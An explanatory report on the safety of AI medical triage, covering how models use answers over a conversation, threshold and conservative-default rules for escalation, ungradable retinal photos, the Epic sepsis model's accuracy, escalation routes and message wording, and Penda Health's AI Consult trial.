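Asking is useful only if the answers affect the advice. In a September 2026 study by Srirag and colleagues, six models were given triage conversations in which a nurse had already asked the questions, so the models only had to use the answers. The researchers generated 425 conversations from real emergency department records, spread almost evenly across the five ESI levels, and two clinicians wrote 50 more. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two versions of Gemma 4 and two of Qwen 3.5. Each model rated urgency five times, first after four turns, which cover the main complaint, and then after each further quarter of the conversation.

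Agreement with the correct level did not improve after the fourth turn of the generated conversations. It was between 0.32 and 0.47 after four turns and between 0.33 and 0.46 at the end. Only the two Qwen models changed by more than chance could explain, and both got worse. Agreement was higher on the clinicians' conversations, between 0.48 and 0.63 at the end, but it did not reliably improve as those conversations went on either.

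Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint, meaning they settle on a level early and barely adjust it. In their test, deleting the first four turns lowered agreement by up to 0.21 at the first point but by only 0.01 to 0.09 at the end, probably because the models could infer the complaint from later turns. Deleting later turns changed final agreement by about 0.02 at most. The evidence that models make poor use of later answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the opening determines the final decision.

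For the four Gemma and Qwen models, the researchers could also measure the probability each model gave to the correct level. It typically fell by a factor of two to six over the conversation. Agreement changed much less, so the models had probably come to give their wrong answers higher probability.

When the models could choose when to commit to an urgency level, most did so a quarter or half of the way through the information that followed the main complaint, while the expert clinicians tended to wait longer. Committing early is right when a patient is clearly in danger, but caution does not explain why these models did it. When they had to give a level at every point, all six rated the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were.

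A Mass General Brigham study of 21 models found a similar weakness in diagnosis. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* reports that the models were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes before it.

The models in the triage study had the ESI rules in their instructions, so giving a model the rules is evidently not enough. A designer could take the decision away from the model, as Noora Health did with TRACE. If the patient says yes to a screening question, a written rule escalates the case whatever the model concludes from the rest. But Noora tested TRACE on single messages, so its results don't show how well this would work over a whole conversation.

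### Whether systems must prove themselves on incomplete histories

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that no system should triage patients alone until it has proved safe with patients who leave out information. Missing a brain haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so when a history is incomplete, a careful clinician considers more explanations, investigates more readily and asks for what is missing. Language models are trained to continue text plausibly and to give answers that people like, and neither goal rewards noticing what a patient has not said. A test that supplies a complete history can't show whether a model would notice that something was missing.

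In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday, but doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase. The tool suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. When prompted, it lists a brain haemorrhage as a possibility, but it never asks how the headache started.

Sivanathan and colleagues support their argument with Auger and Scott (2026), *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. The models' diagnoses were 97.5% accurate when they had complete histories of headache. When the histories contained only 20% of the information, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose from 5.2% to 13.8%. This rate more than doubled, although Sivanathan and colleagues write that it "barely moved". The models still failed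 to recognise that they couldn't yet decide in about 86% of the cases with incomplete histories, and they considered no more explanations than they had with complete ones.

Published success rates can leave out the hardest patients too. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases where the system was sufficiently confident, and in 87.0% of the others. The study also included only patients with a single, fairly clear problem. A clinic trial of Google's AMIE, which interviews patients, excluded anyone staff thought needed emergency care.

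The explanation from training is the weaker half of the argument. Sivanathan and colleagues acknowledge that designers can add deliberate questioning to a model, and they cite SymptomAI as an example of this working. The case for better tests doesn't depend on that explanation, because tests that give a system only complete histories don't show whether it can cope with the man who writes just "heartburn".

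One objection to longer questioning is that it delays help, which matters most to the people in greatest danger. Some users will also give up and decide for themselves. More questions don't guarantee a better answer either. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

There is little evidence that questioning drives users away. About 40,000 people enrolled in the SymptomAI study and only 13,917 completed a conversation, but that total combines all five versions, and some people may have enrolled out of curiosity, without symptoms to discuss. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group. Each group lost between 20 and 30 people, and the chatbot groups did not lose significantly more than the control group. However, those participants were paid,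 and none had to complete a fixed interview. Neither study measured how many people would abandon a triage service because of its screening questions, or how many of those people would have an emergency.

Asking about the most serious symptoms first would mostly answer the objection about delay. SymptomAI could take six turns to reach its advice on urgent care, but a system that screens for danger first could give the same advice after one or two. Only patients who had said no to the most serious questions would go on to the longer interview, so anyone who quit partway through it would already have answered those questions.

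## Conservative defaults: where to draw the line and what to do when unsure

Even after the man with "heartburn" has answered the assistant's questions, it can only estimate how likely he is to be having a heart attack. Designers must therefore decide in advance how likely an emergency must be before the system sends someone to hospital. They must also decide what the system does when it can't make an estimate because an answer is missing, a photograph is blurred or the software has crashed. The cautious action it takes in those cases is called a conservative default.

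### The threshold rule

The standard rule comes from medical decision theory. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treatment to a patient who has it, and H the harm of treatment to a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit, p × B, exceeds its expected harm, (1 − p) × H, which happens when p is above 1 / (1 + B/H).

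In triage, escalation takes the place of treatment. B becomes C_under, the cost of missing an emergency, and H becomes C_over, the cost of a needless escalation. The system should escalate when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. So the assistant can be fairly sure that the man has acid reflux and still be right to send him to hospital.

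C_under measures the harm that escalation would prevent, which can be less than the total harm from the illness. It is large for a heart attack because hospital treatment works and delay is dangerous. It would be small if the patient was about to call an ambulance anyway.

Pauker and Kassirer also covered the case where the doctor can order a test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision. The National Academies give the example of a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would skip that test because they would treat the patient either way.

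A system can use the same reasoning to choose which questions to ask. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with heartburn, the answer to whether the discomfort began during exertion moved the chance of a heart attack from 1% to either 13% or 0.4%. Those figures lie on opposite sides of a 2% threshold, so the question is worth asking.

### Who sets the costs

C_over and C_under have no standard values. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that calculated thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from the ones clinicians use. One explanation is that people don't weigh outcomes as the theory assumes, and may act partly to avoid regret. Another is that the original model left out the patient's values. An uninsured patient might consider a needless emergency visit twice as bad as the designer did, which would raise the threshold from 2% to 3.8%.

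*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) scored the same set of answers using different penalties for errors. It gave three language models 200 synthetic cases of fever, based on statistics from Nigerian clinics. For each case, the models had to choose between referring the patient immediately, referring them that day and treating them at the clinic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 immediately referred all 100 emergencies. It also immediately referred 51 of the 60 patients who needed only same-day referral, and kept four of the 60 at the clinic.

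When the researchers set the penalty for treating an emergency at the clinic to 50, referring everyone immediately resulted in a lower average penalty than any of the three models, at 0.70 per case compared with 0.91 for Claude. Claude missed no emergencies, so its extra penalty must have come from the four patients it kept at the clinic.

A second set of penalties assigns 20 to the same miss and 2 or 3 to a needless immediate referral. Under these penalties, the published counts give an average of 1.20 per case for referring everyone and at most 0.90 for Claude, so Claude does better. The paper reports 1.91 for Claude, but its own counts and penalties do not produce that figure. Half of the test cases were emergencies, which makes referring everyone look much better than it would in ordinary use.

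### What a low threshold costs when emergencies are rare

Suppose a health assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations, and 1% of them involve an emergency. It flags 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the other conversations unflagged (its specificity).

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,000 | 108,500 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 891,000 | 891,500 |
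| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The assistant misses 500 emergencies and raises 99,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 9%. It still does well if a miss is as harmful as 50 needless escalations. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, its errors total 124,000 units (500 × 50 + 99,000). Flagging nobody would result in 500,000 units, and sending everyone to hospital would result in 990,000, making it the worst of the three policies at this base rate.

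Suppose the designers now lower the cut-off, which raises sensitivity to 97% but reduces specificity to 80%. The assistant catches 200 more emergencies but raises another 99,000 false alarms, or 495 for each extra emergency. Overall precision is still 4.7%, above the 2% threshold, so a designer who checked only that figure might approve the change. But the people newly flagged have only a 0.2% chance of an emergency, which is below the threshold, so under the threshold rule the assistant should not flag them.

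### Defaults for missing, conflicting and failed inputs

The threshold rule requires a probability, which the system often has no good way to estimate. Designers therefore write fixed defaults for the most common kinds of uncertainty.

One default is to treat an unanswered critical question as a yes. If a patient doesn't say whether she can finish a sentence without stopping for breath, the system asks again and escalates if she still doesn't answer. This is sensible partly because someone who is confused or fighting for breath may stop typing. But it would be a bad rule to apply to every question. In the example above, a man who skips the question about exertion still has only a 1% chance of a heart attack, which is below the 2% threshold. Designers should reserve this default for questions where a yes would call for an ambulance and where a person in trouble might fail to reply.

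Another default is to resolve ties upward. If a system can't choose between "see a doctor today" and "go to the emergency department", it recommends the emergency department. The same applies when two detectors disagree. Suppose a rule engine and a language model each catch 80% of emergencies and each wrongly flag 10% of other patients. If their errors are independent, escalating whenever either one raises a flag catches 96% of emergencies and wrongly flags 19% of the rest. The real gain would be smaller, because a vague message tends to defeat both detectors. (Ties also arise among the clinicians who set the correct answers for a test.)

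When the system can't interpret an input, such as a voice message drowned out by traffic or a dark photograph of a rash, it should pass the case to a person. It should never treat an unclear input as a normal one.

Software can also time out, or return text that the rest of the system can't interpret. Gabriel and Olawuyi allow for this in their definition of a triage model, which returns either one of three urgency levels or a failed output. When the output fails, the system needs a message that people wrote in advance, telling patients that it couldn't assess them and listing the symptoms that call for an ambulance. The app should store that message on the phone, because a server that is down can't send it. A checking tool needs an equivalent for clinicians, such as "not assessed", because a doctor may take a blank space to mean that the tool found nothing wrong.

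### Abstention and selective prediction

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case on. Researchers call it selective prediction when a system abstains because its confidence is below a set threshold. They describe such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, but it also lowers coverage, which leaves more cases for someone else to handle.

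The autonomous primary care system that Sivanathan and colleagues describe worked this way, and its diagnoses were more reliable above the confidence cut-off than below it. The cut-off held back 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the correct diagnosis. But most of the diagnoses it held back were right, and a clinician would still have had to look at them.

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a triage system should measure how confident it is that it has excluded the dangerous explanations, rather than how confident it is in the leading diagnosis. If an assistant gives reflux a 95% probability, there may still be a 5% chance that the man is having a heart attack, well above a 2% threshold. They also cite a benchmark in which almost no model identified questions that missing information had made unanswerable, so asking a model whether it is sure is a weak safeguard.

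### Conformal methods and their guarantee

Many models produce scores that aren't probabilities at all. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 from the hospital model they tested does not mean a 60% risk. Conformal methods are a family of statistical techniques that can set a cut-off on such a score and still guarantee a maximum error rate. To limit missed emergencies to 5%, a designer could proceed as follows:

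1. Collect 99 confirmed emergencies that played no part in training the model, and have the model score each one for urgency.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the acceptable miss rate by the number of cases plus one (0.05 × 100 = 5), and use the fifth-lowest score as the cut-off.
4. Flag every new patient who scores at or above it.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranking. If the next emergency is drawn from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system misses it only if it falls in one of the lowest five places. In general, for an acceptable miss rate α,

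P(new emergency scores at or above the cut-off) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but with a useless model the cut-off will be so low that the system flags nearly everyone. Limiting misses to 1% takes at least 99 confirmed emergencies. A stricter limit of 0.1% takes at least 999, which is a lot for a rare condition.

Conformal methods can also give each patient a set of possible urgency levels, with a guarantee that the set contains the correct level for, say, 95% of patients. If the set contains both self-care and the emergency department, the conservative default is to act on the more urgent one. The guarantee applies to patients overall, so if only 1% have an emergency, the sets could be wrong for every one of them and still meet the 95% target. Calibrating on emergencies alone, as in the steps above, avoids this problem.

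The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new patients are similar enough to the calibration patients to have been shuffled in with them. Suppose the 99 emergencies came from people who wrote fluent English and described their symptoms fully. Patients who write two vague words will tend to get lower scores, and the system will miss more than 5% of their emergencies. The method includes no check that would reveal this to the designer. Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average, and the rate may be much higher for people with unusual symptoms.

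The right cut-off may vary widely between hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the score at which the same model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a hospital that used another's cut-off could miss far more cases than it expected.

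### Photographs that eye-screening software cannot grade

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI the US Food and Drug Administration authorised, checks photographs of the retina for this damage. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

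Before IDx-DR looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks whether the photographs are in focus, well exposed and centered on the right part of the eye. If they aren't, the operator retakes them and may use drops to widen the pupils. About a quarter of patients needed the drops. The software still couldn't grade 33 of the 852 patients who had a reference grade from specialists. Ten of those 33 had disease that called for a referral.

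The trial's main figures exclude these 33 patients. The table shows the results of counting them as referrals or as healthy, with percentages calculated from the trial's counts.

| The 33 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as referrals | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| Counted as healthy | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

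Referring all 33 finds the ten with disease but sends the other 23 to an eye specialist unnecessarily. Treating all 33 as healthy would have brought sensitivity below the trial's 85% target, even with the same software. The first row alone doesn't show which outcome a clinic will get, because that depends on what its staff do with a result of "insufficient image quality".

Another product, EyeArt, builds the referral into the software. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) analysed 101,710 patient visits. EyeArt returned "refer" for the 0.9% of visits it couldn't screen, and the researchers counted these as positive results.

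Referring every patient with ungradable photographs adds few referrals when such photographs are this rare. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports a much higher rate. The software couldn't grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients, while human graders couldn't grade 13.1%. Referring everyone the software couldn't grade would send about one patient in five to a specialist, and many of them live in rural areas.

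Better photographs reduce the problem. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of a product called AEYE-DS. Operators made up to three attempts, and if those failed, they gave eye drops and tried up to three more times before accepting that there would be no result. The software could grade more than 99% of patients. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

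However, a high rate of gradable images isn't always good news, because a default of referring ungradable images protects patients only if the software detects them. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes software that graded nearly every eye at a health centre in India. Human graders could not grade 50 of 686 eyes, including 21 with cataracts, which cloud the lens. The software rejected only four of those 50, and none of the 21 with cataracts.

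### Many alarms and many misses: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an emergency in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a company whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis. The model calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a cut-off the hospital has chosen.

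In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When a model separates sick patients from others this poorly, moving the cut-off only trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse.

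Epic had reported much better results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

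Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters and found it better than the first version at every site and every cut-off. When both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 7% to 14% for the first and 13% to 26% for the second. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

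*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston without retraining it. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system. The studies defined sepsis and chose the cut-off differently, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

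| Test | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version, Michigan | 33% | 12% |
| Second version, four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13–26% |
| Second version, not retrained (Tuttle and colleagues) | 62% | 14.5% |
| Second version, retrained (Dutta and colleagues) | 82% | 11% |

The second version catches many more cases with about the same or better precision, but roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of the patients it flags still do not have sepsis. The definition of sepsis matters too. At Mass General Brigham, 1.2% to 2.9% of patients counted as having sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

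These figures count each patient once, even if a nurse sees several alerts for that patient. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions. To reduce alert fatigue, hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the model became barely better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis, probably because an early false alarm muted a later, correct one.

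Epic also advises against relying on the model's score in the first hour of a hospital visit unless a standard blood count result is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before that point, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The 60% in the table doesn't include these patients, so the model gave a useful warning in only about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases.

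There is some evidence that the alerts help patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients at one hospital. Patients whose clinicians saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner, which is a benefit in sepsis, but the study was too small to show much about the effect on deaths.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports a much larger effect in one health system. After the alerts went live, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that the researchers' statistical model predicted without the alerts. The study was not randomised, and a drop of a third is hard to believe. Patients with sepsis accounted for 36% to 54% of hospital deaths in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. If the same was true here,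 the alerts would have had to prevent roughly 60% to 90% of deaths among patients with sepsis. Some of the difference probably has another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients.

### The case against defaulting upward

A needless trip to the emergency department can mean hours of waiting, a large bill and a frightening night. It may lead to more tests, some of them risky. It also takes up staff time and can delay care for someone who is sicker, a harm that falls on neither the patient who was referred nor the company behind the assistant. Sivanathan and colleagues want systems to be more cautious, but they accept this objection. They argue that a system that refers everyone whenever it is unsure only replaces one indiscriminate rule with another. They don't put a number on the harm, and without one, C_over remains largely a guess.

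The threshold rule accounts for all of these harms through C_over. Someone who thinks emergency departments are dangerously crowded should argue for a higher C_over, and so a higher threshold, rather than against the rule itself.

Designers can also make escalation less burdensome. If a nurse can call the patient back within minutes, a false alarm leads only to a short conversation. If that call is a tenth as burdensome as a needless hospital visit and just as good at catching a heart attack, the threshold for escalation falls from 2% to 0.2%. The system can then be far more cautious without filling the emergency department. Eye screening works on this principle, since a specialist examines every patient the software refers. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that false positives therefore don't raise the risk of unnecessary treatment.

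There is also some evidence that more alarms need not lead to more treatment. In the study that reported the large fall in deaths, clinicians gave antibiotics to 43.5% of inpatients after the sepsis alerts went live, compared with the 47.0% the researchers had expected. The doubts about the fall in deaths apply here too, but the result shows no sign of a surge in needless antibiotics. Another reason to lean towards caution is that people in the trial by Bean and colleagues tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was, with or without a chatbot.

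The loss of trust is harder to answer, because it means false alarms can lead to missed emergencies. Tuttle and colleagues doubt that clinicians could keep working with 24 false alerts for every true one, and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tuned its alert thresholds with this danger in mind. Patients can also start ignoring alerts. In the example of 1,000,000 conversations, the assistant correctly flags 9,500 emergencies and misses 500. If frequent false alarms have taught a fifth of the people it flags to ignore its advice, another 1,900 stay at home, which leaves 2,400 without help. A less sensitive assistant that flagged only 9,000 emergencies, but whose advice only 5% of people ignored, would leave 1,450 without help.

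## Escalation: from a detected warning sign to a person who acts

Detecting an emergency helps the patient only if someone acts on it, whether that is the patient, a nurse, a doctor or an ambulance dispatcher. Designers have four main ways to reach that person, and a system can use more than one for the same case.

### Four escalation routes

The table gives a sensible version of each route. Its time limits are examples, because the right limit depends on the illness and the service.

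| Route | Trigger | Time limit | Receiver | Information passed on | If nobody responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to call emergency services | A red flag for something that can kill within hours | Immediate | The patient, then the dispatcher | Whatever the patient says on the phone | The assistant repeats the instruction and asks what is stopping the patient |
| Live transfer | A possible emergency that a clinician could settle with a few questions | One or two minutes | A nurse or doctor on duty | The conversation, with the red flag at the top | The assistant tells the patient to call emergency services |
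| Review queue | A problem that needs a clinician but can wait | Minutes to hours, depending on urgency | Whoever is working through the queue | The message, its urgency rating and the patient's phone number | The case goes to a second clinician, and the patient gets advice on where to go meanwhile |
| Blocking alert | A dangerous gap or decision in a clinician's record | Before the clinician's next step | The clinician treating the patient | The problem and a suggested action | The software alerts a senior colleague |

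The assistant can tell someone to call emergency services at any hour, without any staff. But it can't tell whether the man with "heartburn" has called, and the dispatcher knows nothing about the conversation. Once he has agreed to call, the assistant could give him a sentence to read to the dispatcher, such as "I'm 58 and I've had chest discomfort since I climbed the stairs."

A live transfer to a nurse can prevent a needless trip to hospital, but it can also delay an ambulance if the patient spends eight minutes on hold before the nurse tells him to call one. When the danger is already clear, the system should tell the patient to call an ambulance before any transfer.

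A review queue lets a few clinicians cover many patients, as at Noora Health, where nurses work through the messages that TRACE has marked. A queue is safe only for patients who can wait as long as it might take. A blocking alert reaches a clinician who is already with the patient, but the click that dismisses it doesn't prove that the clinician has read it.

### Wording an emergency message

Suppose the assistant writes to the man: "Heartburn is common and usually harmless. Occasionally it can be related to the heart, so consider seeing a doctor, or call 911 if it gets worse. An antacid may help in the meantime." Every sentence is defensible, but the message opens with a reason to stay at home and then gives him three options, the easiest of which is the antacid. He also has to judge for himself whether he is getting worse.

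A better message is "Call 911 now. You could be having a heart attack, which can feel like heartburn." It starts with the one urgent action, leaves out the reassurance, and mentions the possible diagnosis only to give him a reason to call. Tips on reflux can wait until a clinician has ruled out a heart attack.

He may reply that he gets heartburn all the time. *That's just Future Medicine*, an interview study of symptom checker app users, found that they weighed the advice against their own experience and how plausible the result seemed. The assistant's second attempt should therefore answer the reason he gave. It could point out that this episode began on the stairs, repeat the instruction, and ask whether anyone is with him. It should also ask what is stopping him, because repeating the medical argument won't help if he is worried about the bill or has a child asleep upstairs. It shouldn't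 return to ordinary heartburn advice just because he changes the subject.

These rules are based more on reasoning, and on clinicians' objections to the kind of diluted advice Mancoridis and Hitzig describe, than on trials comparing different wordings.

### How consumer assistants hand patients over

Loop Health's *Emergency Handling* describes how the company's assistant, Luna, uses ordinary software to search each user's message for emergency keywords before the language model runs. Phrases such as "chest pain", "can't breathe" and "seizure" trigger a fixed response that tells the user to call 911 immediately and then gives first aid instructions. The language model plays no part in this response, so it can't delay or soften it.

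For symptoms on a second list, which includes "severe headache" and "fainting", Luna checks the patient's record for known risks before it escalates. So a person with a sudden, terrible headache and no recorded risks might not get the emergency message, and the man's "heartburn" is on neither list. If a user dismisses the warning, for example by saying it was a joke, another function checks whether the user may still be at risk. Luna logs each detected emergency and flags the conversation for review, but it notifies staff only "if configured". Loop Health gives no time limit for the review.

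*Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes Einstein Conecta, the app of a private hospital in São Paulo. Patients choose one of 17 symptom questionnaires, and the app then either tells them to go to an emergency department or puts them in a queue for a video consultation with a doctor. It does not send an ambulance. The doctors referred about 14% of the patients they saw to an emergency department, so the consultations also serve as a second check.

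Symptomate, a free website run by the company Infermedica, is not part of a particular health system. It recommends one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and leaves the user to act on the recommendation.

Einstein Conecta connects patients with no red flags to a doctor, while patients with a red flag are told to seek emergency care and have to find it on their own. This makes sense because a video consultation can't treat a heart attack. But none of the three companies' accounts reports how many people told to seek emergency care received it, or how long it took them.

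### Whether people follow the advice

People generally say they follow triage advice. In the survey *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 28% of those who had received a recommendation said they always followed such advice, 60% said they did most of the time, and 12% said they rarely did. Most had been advised to consult a health professional, which is easier to agree to than calling an ambulance.

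Infermedica asked Symptomate users what they intended to do straight after they received their advice. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compares the site's original questionnaire with a newer chatbot. Both use the same software to choose the level of care, and the chatbot adds a language model that interprets what users write. The table shows the share of respondents who intended to follow each recommendation.

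| Recommendation | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine appointment | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Appointment within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The chatbot roughly doubled the share of people who intended to follow emergency advice, but nearly nine in ten of those it advised to call an ambulance still didn't intend to. The true figures could be quite different, because only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey, and people calling an ambulance are unlikely to stop to answer one. Some people who rejected the ambulance may have planned to drive to hospital. Clinicians did not review the cases, so some users may have been right to ignore the advice.

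Users also chose their version, so the chatbot may have attracted people who were more willing to follow its advice. The chatbot took about twice as long as the questionnaire, and 46% of those who started a chat left before they received a recommendation, compared with 27% for the questionnaire. All four researchers are affiliated with Infermedica.

The Brazilian app's records show what users did rather than what they intended to do. Users tried again after two-thirds of the questionnaires that ended in advice to go to an emergency department, compared with 9% of those that ended in a video consultation. (Accorsi and colleagues describe these as shares of users, but the totals exceed the number of users, so they must be shares of completed questionnaires.) One person tried 63 times. Few users went back to change an answer, and most started again with a different complaint, perhaps to find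 one that led to a video consultation.

The app may have encouraged this by sending people to hospital too readily, since 59% of questionnaires ended in that advice. But a patient who reports chest pain and then starts again under "headache" still has chest pain, so a safer app would carry the first red flag over to the next attempt. If a patient keeps starting again, it could also connect them to a nurse, who could ask why they don't want to go to hospital.

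There is less evidence on the care people go on to receive. A scoping review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, but the underlying studies mostly measured what people intended to do. Cheng (2026), on the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study of actual care that found more appropriate use of health services. That could mean fewer needless visits, so it doesn't establish that people with emergencies went to hospital.

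### How Penda Health's AI Consult works

Clinicians don't always act on advice either, and the fullest evidence comes from Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. In 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its record software, which let clinicians press a button to ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for advice on a case.

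*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians tended to press the button when a case was unclear and skip it when the case looked familiar. This is a poor way to catch hidden emergencies, such as a heart attack that feels like heartburn, because they look like familiar cases.

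Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician fills in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends GPT-4o everything recorded so far, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of each type of alert.
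3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for critical ones, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is. After a change, the model checks the record again.

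Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of the half-written note, which produced another red alert, and so on. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

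Penda also had to adjust the thresholds for red alerts. Early versions raised one whenever part of the patient's history was missing. The omissions were real, but fixing them all would have required a drastic change in how Penda's clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Penda made these changes by rewriting the instructions and examples it gave the model, since there was no numerical cut-off to change.

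A yellow alert can also catch a serious condition. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The design allowed her to ignore the alert, and if she had, the boy would have gone home.

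### The 39,849-visit study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the other half, the model ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

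After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about six fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100 visits) than clinicians without it. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some problems before it flagged them.

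Patients did not report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

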